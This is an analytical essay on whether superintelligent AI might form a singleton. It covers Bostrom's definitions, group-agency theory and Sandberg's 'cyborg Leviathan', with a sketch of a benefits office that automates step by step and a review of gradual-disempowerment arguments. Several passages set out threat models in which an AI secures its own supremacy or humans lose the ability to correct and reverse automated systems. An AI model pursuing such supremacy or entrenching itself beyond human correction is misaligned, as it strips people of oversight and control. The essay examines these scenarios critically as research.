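# Will superintelligences become a single agent? Singletons, collective intelligence and the cyborg Leviathan

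## What is a singleton, and what would count as one?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the late 1990s when discussing what might happen after machines become far more intelligent than people. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Writers on AI and the long-term future still use it to ask whether advanced AI will lead to one supreme power or many powers that have to coexist.

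Much of the debate over whether superintelligences will become a single agent depends on what counts as "one". A planet run by a single machine would clearly count. A planet of a billion machines under a shared set of laws might count too, while a planet where every machine is a copy of the same program might not.

### Bostrom's definition

The idea first took shape on an internet mailing list. In a September 1998 post titled *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. He was correcting Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on superintelligent machines, who had associated the idea with a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom answered that this could mislead, because a singleton might choose to host ruthless competition inside itself.

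Two months later, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He was sure that a singleton need not have a single mind and could contain many independent ones, including human minds. The concept had more to do with global efficiency. His example of a world too wasteful to be a singleton was a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson, in which colonists race each other across space and burn up resources that nobody owns. Bostrom left open what a singleton would be efficient *for*, but one aim he mentioned was to let humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion. Peter McCluskey replied on the list that the right name for this was "noncoercive world government", and that the phrase probably sounds odd because it is hard to have everything Bostrom wanted at once.

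Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that appeared in a philosophy journal the following year, gave the definition that later writers cite. The agency at the top has, among its powers, these two:

- it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy;
- it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

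This definition is more demanding than the 1998 version. A power that has no outside rival but cannot stop a growing rebellion would have met the old definition but does not meet the new one. The same is true of a power that nobody can dislodge but that cannot govern.

The note also contains a reply of sorts to McCluskey, since Bostrom treats world government as only one of many types of singleton. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would count. A superintelligent machine would count if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would an "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, if it came to dominate the world.

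Two further forms of singleton have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. The second is a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might require its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor who complies, holdouts lose by staying outside, and self-interest may bring them in until the code is universal. Bostrom requires the code to prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, so a universal habit of politeness would not count.

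On his account, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. The standard example is an arms race, where every party would be better off if all of them stopped, but none can safely stop alone. Singletons can otherwise differ almost without limit. One could contain a great variety of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does today. A machine singleton could limit itself to guaranteeing security and be virtually undetectable in daily life. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate an existing one.

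The breadth of the definition is useful, but it makes forecasts about "the singleton" hard to compare unless it is clear which sense the forecaster means. The entry on singletons on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". A blog essay, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), uses the word much more narrowly, for one ultimate AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human breadth of ability) that controls everything. Someone who finds a lone ruling machine far-fetched may therefore not disagree with Bostrom, whose singleton could be a federation of humans and machines under one constitution.

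### Superintelligence and the multipolar alternative

Superintelligence is a separate idea from a singleton. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every cognitive field, and this definition leaves open how many such systems there will be and whom they will obey. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter.

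A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, a year of thinking would take less than an hour. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and does best on tasks that its members can split up and work on in parallel. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, however long they have, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the distinction matters more for how a superintelligence starts out than for what it could achieve.

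The collective form complicates the counting because it is one system by one standard and many minds by another. Its members might be as loosely connected as the world's scientists are now, or so tightly linked that it is natural to call them a single mind, and there is no obvious point at which one becomes the other. According to the reading group's notes, adding people is probably not as useful as adding speed. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person running at ten times the speed will find it in a tenth of the time. The notes make an exception for diversity, since a group can bring several kinds of knowledge to a problem. However, a single fast system could also try different approaches one after another.

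More recent work compares superintelligence with organisations rather than individuals. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They compare it with at least tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and expect the machine to finish perhaps ten times sooner. They note that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel. They chose such a high threshold partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. That is sensible for a report about capability, but it leaves open whether those instances would count as a single agent.

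Genewein and colleagues leave open what form a machine society would take. In one sketch, huge numbers of nearly identical sub-agents continuously share knowledge and cooperate to an extreme degree. In another, very diverse specialists and generalists organise themselves through something like market competition. The first sounds like a singleton, but the paper refers to "one or more" such super-collectives. Two of them, each perfectly united internally but hostile to the other, would not be a singleton.

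Such a world is usually called multipolar, meaning that several independent agencies hold power at the highest level and none can overrule the others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes large numbers of AIs with roughly equal power, either in a fairly stable equilibrium or at least for a long period. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario more briefly, as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition is slightly too broad, because if rival powers agreed to set up a common authority above themselves, nobody would have taken over, yet the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A world can also be multipolar only temporarily.

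### Four cases

The four difficult cases below make the definition easier to grasp. Bostrom settles only one of them himself. The verdicts on the other three come from checking for the two powers in his definition.

**Rival firms run copies of one model.** The copies are not a singleton. They may have identical parameters and still work against each other, because they follow different firms' instructions, and governments have authority over the firms. It is unclear whether the copies are even one mind. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, asked how we would tell superminds apart if they could communicate, fuse and subdivide at enormous speed, but did not answer. Genewein and colleagues expect similar AIs to be able to pool what they learn. Instances that did so would have a better claim to be one mind than instances that competing firms keep apart. But the copies would become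 a singleton only if they shared a goal that outweighed their instructions, acted on it together, and could prevail over both firms and governments.

**AI systems live under a treaty they cannot break.** The systems keep separate minds and separate goals. Whether the arrangement is a singleton depends on what the treaty covers. One that merely forbids attacks leaves most features of the world outside anyone's control, so it lacks the second power in Bostrom's definition. One that also allocates resources, settles disputes and restrains newcomers who never signed comes very close to Bostrom's self-enforcing code. Even if no member can break the treaty, an outsider could still overturn it. A treaty that nobody can amend also constrains every decision without making any, so it seems a stretch to call it a decision-making agency. Bostrom's wording would probably admit it if the resulting behaviour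 were coordinated and goal-directed enough.

A world market with no authority above it is not a singleton, although prices coordinate the plans of billions of people and one could reasonably describe the whole as a kind of collective intelligence. Such a market has no means of stopping an arms race or a scramble for unowned resources, and Bostrom used Hanson's wasteful race through space as his example of what a singleton excludes. If a world authority could intervene but preferred not to, that world would be a singleton, even though daily life might look the same and firms might compete just as hard. The two worlds differ in what would happen if somebody threatened the order, so it is difficult to tell them apart when nobody does.

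**A world state has an independent space colony within reach.** Bostrom says this state is not a singleton, even if it governs every person on Earth. The colony is a second agency at the highest level, and it could become a threat. If the colony were so far away that neither side could affect the other, there might be two singletons, since he allows many to exist in the universe if they are out of causal contact. If the colony came under the state's authority, there would be one. So a singleton is the only agency at the highest level within its reach, but not necessarily in the universe.

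Having one mind, one set of goals and one highest authority are different properties, though people often confuse them. Identical minds can serve competing masters. A large state can have a supreme authority even though its citizens disagree about a great deal. Agents with the same goal can still conflict if each wants *itself* to come out on top. Bostrom defines a singleton by the last property, a single highest authority. His list of possible singletons includes a world whose values have converged, which fits the definition less easily because nobody there gives orders. Agreement could replace authority only if it were deep enough that no serious challenge ever arose.

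### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In the 2005 note he calls this an open question and says he thinks it is "more likely true than not". He points to a long historical trend towards larger units of social organisation, and to technologies that might help a singleton form, such as surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI. He also says that cryptography could make strong central control harder as more of life moves online.

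The claim is weaker than it may sound. Bostrom's "singleton thesis" of September 1998 was that a *permanent* singleton would form in the *non-distant* future. By 2005 he had dropped both conditions, and permanence had become something that might happen once a singleton existed. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so no length of multipolar history could refute the hypothesis while intelligent life survives. The definition is also broad enough that a world republic, a machine ruler or a universal moral code would each make the hypothesis true. "More likely than not" is a modest estimate for a hypothesis this broad, but would be a much bolder one for a single ruling AI. The hypothesis does not imply a good outcome, as Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

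Advanced AI might produce a singleton in five main ways. One AI project could get far enough ahead of all the others to stop them from catching up. One organisation could absorb the rest, if AI removes the inefficiencies that now limit how large a firm or state can grow. Rival superintelligences could agree to merge, replacing their separate goals with a compromise that they all pursue. Advanced minds could independently arrive at the same values, leaving them nothing important to fight over. Finally, human institutions and AI could gradually combine into one collective agent, which the researcher Anders Sandberg calls a "cyborg Leviathan".

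## When does a group think or act as one?

A singleton can contain many minds, so forecasting one requires some idea of when many minds make up a single agent. Group agency is easy to confuse with collective intelligence, which is a group's ability to solve problems, measured for the group as a whole. A group agent is a group organised so that it holds beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them coherently. A group can have either property without the other.

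A group can answer questions well without acting as one. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski and colleagues in which people took an intelligence test alone and online. The researchers then sorted them at random into imaginary groups and took each group's answer to a question to be the one its members had chosen most often. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, while groups of twelve scored the equivalent of 145. But the groups existed only in the researchers' data. Their members never met, and the groups had no goals. A parish council, by contrast, may pursue a clear policy consistently for years even if most of its beliefs are wrong.

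### Measuring the intelligence of a group

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain many correlated scores. In individuals, the largest factor usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), randomly assigning 699 people to groups.

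In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the next for 18%. In the second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the two factors accounted for 44% and 20%. A stricter calculation, which counts only the variation that the tasks have in common, lowers the main factor's figures to 31% and 35%.

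Woolley and her colleagues also tested whether a group's score on this factor predicted its performance on a new task. In the first study, each group played checkers against a computer, and the correlation was 0.52. In the second, each group did an architectural design task. The group factor again predicted performance, and the members' average intelligence added almost nothing to the prediction. But when 63 people did the design task alone, their own intelligence predicted their results, with a correlation of 0.33.

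Groups scored higher on the factor when their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes (a correlation of 0.26). They scored lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, measured only in the groups that wore badges to record speaking turns). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), largely because the women did better on the emotion test. The factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the most intelligent member. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict a group's score.

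A much larger analysis from the same research programme, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted its score best, followed by its members' individual skill and then by the composition of the group. This gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 paper did. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies were the research team's own, and that most of the published work using other tests, which the analysis left out, disagrees with its findings.

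The main rival explanation is that clever groups are simply groups of clever people. Bates and Gupta (*Smart groups of smart people*, 2016) tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Turn-taking, skill at reading emotions and the number of women had no significant effect. But the studies had only 26, 40 and 40 groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

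Wider research does not settle the matter. In their 2021 review, Rowe and colleagues found that every attempt to reproduce the factor by researchers connected to Woolley had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. The group factor's correlation with performance on later tasks was 0.26, compared with 0.06 for members' average IQ. This is weak evidence that the group factor predicts performance better, because the IQ figure rests on only five samples and around 80% of the studies in the review were too small to detect such relationships reliably. Three earlier meta-analyses of team performance had put the correlation with average IQ at about 0.28.

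Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues gave 105 pairs of people problems that each had one correct answer (*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, 2025). The members' own intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's. Skill at reading emotions still helped somewhat, but equal turn-taking did not. The design favours individual intelligence, because one of the group tests was a parallel form of the test members took alone, and two people have less to coordinate than five. Still, it seems reasonable that a clever member helps most when there is a right answer that the others can recognise.

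It is also unclear whether one factor is enough. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted their own 29 groups better. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, two of whom co-wrote the 2021 meta-analysis, now favour a hierarchical model with three factors: memory, attention and reasoning.

For the singleton question, what the group factor measures matters more than what causes it. Woolley's experimenters told each group what to do, so a high score shows that a group is good at pursuing goals set by others. A group could score well without having any goals of its own.

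### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give an influential account of group agency in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On their view, an agent is a system that represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and acts on both. It must also be minimally rational, so its representations should respond to evidence and fit together, and its actions should make sense in light of them. An agent doesn't have to be clever. One of their examples is a small robot that looks for fallen cylinders and sets them upright.

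This definition doesn't require a brain, so a group can meet it. But a group has to get its beliefs from members who disagree, and majority voting can make the group's beliefs inconsistent even when every member's beliefs are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

Suppose a board of three will build a factory only if demand will grow (P) and the permit will arrive on time (Q). The members vote on P, on Q, and on "P and Q".

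| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's row is consistent, but the bottom row is not. The board believes that demand will grow and that the permit will arrive on time, yet it denies that both will happen. To become consistent, it has to reject P, reject Q, or accept "P and Q", each of which goes against two of its three members. It could take no view on one of the questions, but that would also set aside a majority.

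One solution is to vote only on P and Q separately and infer the rest from the results. The board then builds the factory, even though only A thinks that both conditions hold. Another is to vote only on "P and Q" as a single claim. The board then does not build, but it has no agreed reason for its decision, since most members think demand will grow and most think the permit will arrive. The board's decision therefore depends on the voting procedure, even when its members and their opinions stay the same.

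A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members believes. Suppose a three-member board votes separately on three conditions instead of two, and each member rejects a different one. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the board concludes that all three hold.

If each of the three members were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on P and Q, the original dilemma would arise in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. With a very large number of members, the figure would approach 25%. Real opinions are not random, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that adding voters does not solve the problem.

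A cleverer voting rule does not remove it either. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views, provided each member is consistent;
- give all members equal weight;
- decide every proposition by the same rule, looking only at what members think about that proposition;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements.

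A group could stop weighing its members' opinions equally and adopt one member's opinions. It would be consistent, but its view would be that member's view. List and Pettit prefer that the group stop deciding each proposition separately, so that its judgement on one question can depend on its judgements on others. In practice, earlier decisions often constrain later ones. If the board accepted P in January and Q in March, it has to accept "P and Q" in June or reopen an earlier decision, whatever its members now think.

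In this sense, a group agent has a view of its own. Its beliefs depend entirely on its members and procedures, but polling the members on one question will not reliably reveal what the group believes about it. The proof holds however intelligent the voters are, so a council of superintelligences would face the same problem whenever its members disagreed in certain patterns, although minds that shared all their evidence might disagree less often.

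List extended the account to machines in his 2021 paper *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that organisations and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect society, though organisations run on people and procedures and AI systems run on electronics. Both raise the question of who is responsible for what they do. List tentatively concluded that AI systems, like corporations, might under certain conditions bear responsibility themselves and hold limited rights. He suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or somebody else takes on the liability.

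The comparison also shows that agents can contain other agents. A firm staffed by AI systems might be one agent at the level of the firm and a thousand at the level of its staff. The number of agents therefore depends on the level at which they are counted, and Bostrom's definition refers to the highest level.

### A market, an ant colony, a firm and a state

A market has something like beliefs. Prices combine information that no single trader has, and traders who spot inconsistent prices can profit by correcting them. But it is hard to say what the market wants. Each trader has goals, but the market has no further goal that it would change its behaviour to protect. A market can therefore be highly intelligent, in the sense of solving hard allocation problems, without being an agent.

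An ant colony is harder to classify. In some species, scouts that find a good site for a new nest recruit others to it, and once enough ants have gathered there, they start carrying the rest of the colony over. The colony compares sites that few of its members have seen, settles on one and moves, which seems to meet the minimal definition about as well as the cylinder robot does. But it has no way to state its beliefs, notice that two of them conflict and revise one. Bostrom counts a world whose inhabitants have all come to share the same values as a possible singleton. Like the colony, such a world might be highly coordinated without anyone in charge of settling contradictions.

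Firms are the clearest case of a group that acts as one. A firm has accounts and forecasts that represent its situation, a strategy that sets its goals, and managers who act on them. It also has procedures for resolving conflicts between departments, and it can keep to a plan after everyone who wrote it has left. A firm can do all this without being clever, and may persist with a hopeless product. It can also gradually lose its agency if its divisions start working against each other and head office can no longer stop them.

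A state also meets the conditions, but unevenly. A government can sign a treaty and keep to it through several elections, which requires beliefs and commitments that outlast its members. The same state may subsidise a crop through one ministry and discourage people from eating it through another. In a civil war, the country as a whole may no longer be an agent. To be a singleton, a state would need strong agency in defending its supremacy and controlling the major features of its domain, but its farm policies could still contradict each other.

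### Is group agency only a way of talking?

A sceptic can accept everything above and still deny that groups are agents, since people also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. On this view, "the firm believes demand will grow" is shorthand for facts about people, meetings and documents, and a full description of those facts would leave nothing out.

List and Pettit agree that there is no extra ingredient, but reply that the shorthand has no simple translation. "The board believes P and Q" cannot mean that most members believe it, because in the factory example most of them do not. Many patterns of opinion can produce the same group belief, and one pattern can produce different group beliefs under different procedures. The board's position is usually a better guide to what it will do next than its members' private opinions.

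The reply shows that talk of group beliefs is very hard to replace in practice. It is weaker as a proof that groups are agents in some deeper sense, because an observer who knew every vote and rule could in principle work out the board's decision without mentioning its beliefs. However, an observer who knew the state of every neuron could perhaps do the same for a person, and few people conclude from this that human beliefs are only a way of talking. The sceptic needs some further difference between groups and people. Consciousness is the obvious candidate, but it is not part of the definition of agency.

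A group that has goals and acts on them may or may not be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that group. Having goals and acting on them is a matter of what a system does, and it is controversial whether behaviour of any kind is enough for experience. List argued in a 2018 paper, *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?*, that existing group agents probably have no experiences, because organisations integrate information far less tightly than brains do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had argued in 2015 that materialists, who think that consciousness arises from physical organisation alone, should probably accept that the United States is conscious. Neither view affects what a state can do. A singleton could have firm goals and complete control of its domain without feeling anything, and its members might be conscious even if it was not.

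## What is a cyborg Leviathan?

Thomas Hobbes thought of the state as a machine that people build out of themselves. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), he suggested that watches and other engines that move themselves have a kind of artificial life. He called the state an "artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one and made to protect the people who build it. Sovereignty is its soul, officials are its joints, rewards and punishments are its nerves, laws are its reason and will, sedition is its sickness, and civil war is its death.

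A cyborg Leviathan, in Anders Sandberg's phrase, is a society whose institutions think and coordinate through humans and AI combined. Hobbes described the state as an artificial man made entirely of people. In the cyborg version, software takes over some of the work of carrying out decisions, and later perhaps some of the reasoning and deciding. A state can be a group agent, so it could remain the same agent through this change, much as it does when new officials replace old ones. A cyborg Leviathan can form without anyone building a superintelligent ruler or any machine seizing power.

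The political theorist David Runciman (2023) argues in *The Handover* that people gave states and corporations control over much of their lives long before AI existed. These are artificial agents too, which outlive their members and can do things no individual could. If he is right, how states and companies use AI may matter more than how individuals do. But states and companies have always had to act through people, who could refuse an order or leave. A state that ran on software would depend on people much less.

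### Sandberg's argument

Sandberg begins with the problem Hobbes was trying to solve, which is that people often fail to coordinate even when all of them would gain from it. *Serf's up* (Sandberg, 2023) counts wars, famines and pandemics among the results. People fail partly because nobody can work out what everyone else will do. Institutions reduce how much each person has to work out. A driver who knows that everyone keeps to the left does not have to guess what each oncoming driver intends, and a baker who sees the price of flour does not have to find out how much wheat the world harvested. *Law, Liberty and Leviathan* describes laws, markets and even queues as tools for thinking that cultures have evolved. They let people solve problems together that none of them could solve alone.

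In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people going to a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, even though it is outside his skull, because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

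Sandberg applies the idea to whole societies. A land registry holds more facts about ownership than any citizen could remember, and a court's past judgments preserve the reasoning of long-dead judges. He argues that each society exists within an artificial system of shared thinking, and he means this as more than a metaphor.

Sandberg's continuity thesis is that if paper and procedures can extend human thinking, software can too. This is very plausible for storage, because a land registry does the same job after its clerks move the records to a database. It is less obvious for AI, because an AI system can reach a judgement that no person has made, whereas a ledger contains only what clerks have written in it. Clerks also make judgements, but an AI system that does this is replacing the clerk and not just the ledger.

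Sandberg expects AI to change the balance between three things:

- transaction costs, which are the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that they keep to them;
- economies of scale, since one trained model can serve thousands of offices;
- cognitive labour, such as reading, judging and planning, which AI could make very cheap.

Whether this favours giant organisations or many small ones, people could come to supply a tiny share of an institution's thinking while doing as much of it as before. If an office with ten officials installs software that does the work of a thousand more, the officials will contribute about 1% of the total, even though they work just as hard.

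At that point, Sandberg thinks, individual autonomy may no longer be needed to produce material welfare. *Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, a Stockholm University research project he manages, makes the same argument about markets. A free market needs free people because each person works out what is best for themselves, and the market combines the results. If a computer could coordinate production better, anyone who values liberty only for its economic output would have no reason to protect it. The same would apply to legal principles such as equality before the law, to the extent that their justification is economic. The project calls this conclusion "seemingly unattractive" and asks whether it follows.

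Sandberg thinks AI systems could take power away from people without anyone intending it, or could coordinate society so well that it becomes rational for people to hand over their autonomy. He calls the second possibility the "serfdom conclusion". Hobbes's subjects make a similar trade when they promise to obey a sovereign in return for peace.

"Rational" is ambiguous here, because handing control to an AI system can be rational for each person and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and each would gain 20 units of welfare by letting an AI system run their affairs, but each handover weakens the town's institutions slightly and lowers every resident's welfare by 0.05 units. A resident who hands over gains 20 units and loses only 0.05 from their own handover, so it is the better choice whatever the others do. But if everyone hands over, each resident gains 20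 units and loses 50, a net loss of 30.

To show that everyone *together* should hand over control, Sandberg would also have to argue that autonomy has little value apart from the welfare it produces, which many people would deny. He would also have to argue that the arrangement would stay good once people could no longer leave it. The comparison with serfdom is too optimistic here, because a medieval lord needed his serfs' labour, while an AI system that could do all the work would not need people for anything.

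*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a patient under anaesthetic has no control over the operation, but can choose the surgeon beforehand and sue afterwards. The serfdom conclusion is much more worrying if people also lose the power to choose who makes decisions for them and to hold those decision-makers accountable.

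### Is law already a singleton?

Sandberg calls law a "natural intelligence singleton", a distributed system of human minds that makes behaviour predictable enough for people to cooperate. Whether law meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton depends on the scale considered.

Inside a stable country, law comes fairly close to being a singleton. Courts and police can defeat most challenges to the legal order, and law settles taxes and land ownership, which are much like Bostrom's examples of what a singleton controls. Law also resembles his self-enforcing moral code in that people obey it partly because they expect others to. But it is odd to call law itself an agency, since legislators, judges and officials make the decisions and often disagree.

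Law clearly fails the test for a singleton at the global level. Nearly 200 states have their own legal orders, and no international court can reliably make a great power comply. Sandberg says that *each* human society has such a system, so he is describing many systems, none of them supreme. Law does help solve coordination problems, as a singleton would, which shows that a society can do much of that job without a single mind in charge.

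### A benefits office that automates one step at a time

An imaginary benefits office shows how people might hand over authority without ever deciding to. The office has long queues and makes many mistakes, so it automates in five stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds records and checks forms | Decide every claim |
| 2 | Recommends approval or refusal | Accept or overrule each recommendation |
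| 3 | Decides routine claims | Decide unusual claims and all appeals |
| 4 | Decides all claims and appeals | Write the rules and audit a sample of decisions |
| 5 | Writes the rules and audits itself | Sign the rules |

People could easily start to lose control at stage 2, before software makes any decisions without them at stage 3. An official who handles 20 claims a day has time to read each file and disagree with the software. An official who has to handle 200 has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably accept almost every recommendation, still signing every letter but no longer deciding the claims.

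At stage 4, no person decides any individual claim, but people may still have the kind of control that matters most to democracy. Parliament can change who qualifies, auditors can find mistakes, and ministers can replace the software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) judges control by whether people can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose this influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

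The office could fail this test at stage 5. Ministers still sign the rules, but they cannot judge them without asking the software, and nobody remembers how to run the office by hand. The tax authority's software may also depend on the office's output, in which case switching off the office's software would disrupt tax collection as well as benefits. If the office kept some trained staff and an independent auditor, even stage 5 might be reversible. When people stop being in charge therefore depends both on how much is automated and on whether they keep the knowledge and alternatives they would need to take back control.

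Real governments have made the same mistake with much simpler software. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared people's welfare payments with their annual income, spread evenly over the year, and demanded money back when the two did not match. Many recipients had irregular earnings, so the debts were often wrong, and recipients had to prove the errors themselves. The software only calculated averages, and people had chosen to remove the checks that officials previously did by hand. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars, and a royal commission investigated the scheme. Courts and public pressure can reverse automation, but in this case it took years.

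### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen across the economy, culture and government at once. On its account, people keep these systems roughly in line with human interests partly through explicit choices, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly without trying, because institutions need them. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

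The economy is their clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI did most of the work, wages, which are people's main source of spending power, would shrink. Firms would then have less reason to make what people want, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

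A state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes might also become less responsive to their votes. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other natural resources and tend to be less accountable to their populations. Automating the police and army would remove another check on the state, since human officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Laws drafted and interpreted by machines could become too complex for people to understand without a machine's help.

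The rentier comparison supports the argument but does not prove it. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. But it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work and pay taxes. A fully automated state would not need its people's work or taxes, and no country has yet been in that position.

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why people might not stop the process. Any firm or state that keeps humans in charge may lose to competitors that do not. Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people keep their spending power but become dependent on a state that no longer relies on them.

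*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a milder outcome, *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be rich and safe but have little say over the direction of society. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because the state no longer has any use for them. The paper describes the loss of influence as effectively irreversible and says it could plausibly end in human extinction. Its proposals include measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues, but it says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

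This could start well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, the stage of the argument that best fits the word "cyborg". If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects their human members' values less and less, important work could drift away from what people want while people still do some of it.

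None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Sandberg's term *second-order alignment* also requires the system to fit well with society's institutions. Suppose every citizen has an AI lawyer that files every complaint its client could possibly win. Each lawyer is aligned with its client, but the courts may collapse under the number of cases. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", a similar idea about how humans, AI systems and institutions work together.

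Second-order alignment is only as good as the institutions it refers to. An AI system that fitted perfectly into a secret police force could help it oppress people. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that present institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, but *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions this assumption. If people already struggle to notice when institutions fail them, they may have little ability to correct the new failures that AI brings.

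### Is the software really part of the Leviathan?

Critics of the extended mind would reject an early step in Sandberg's argument. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued that something can affect a mind constantly without being part of it. Otto's notebook helps him find the museum, but on their view his thinking still happens in his head. Similarly, a ministry depends on its electricity supply, but the power station is not part of the ministry's reasoning.

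For institutions, a better test than dependence is whether the rules make a program's output the official decision, because a group agent's procedures determine what counts as its judgement. A program that passes this test does what a vote or a judge did before, so it seems fair to call it part of the agent. It is a tool if officials read its advice and then decide. By this test, the software in the benefits office becomes part of the institution at stage 3, or at stage 2 if officials approve everything.

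Much of Sandberg's argument would hold even if the critics were right, because software can displace people from decisions whether or not it is part of anyone's mind. But AI could not then count as just the latest extension of human thought, which would weaken any reassurance the continuity thesis might offer.

### Could people take back control?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios treat people as far too passive. He points out that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all make matters worse, but real societies also resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

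The machine-breakers are an awkward example for Jedlička, because they did not stop the machines, and he accepts that their direct impact was often brief. Their descendants did gain the vote and stronger unions, but in an economy that still needed workers. A strike cannot put pressure on an employer who can replace everyone. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have labour to withdraw and soldiers can still refuse orders.

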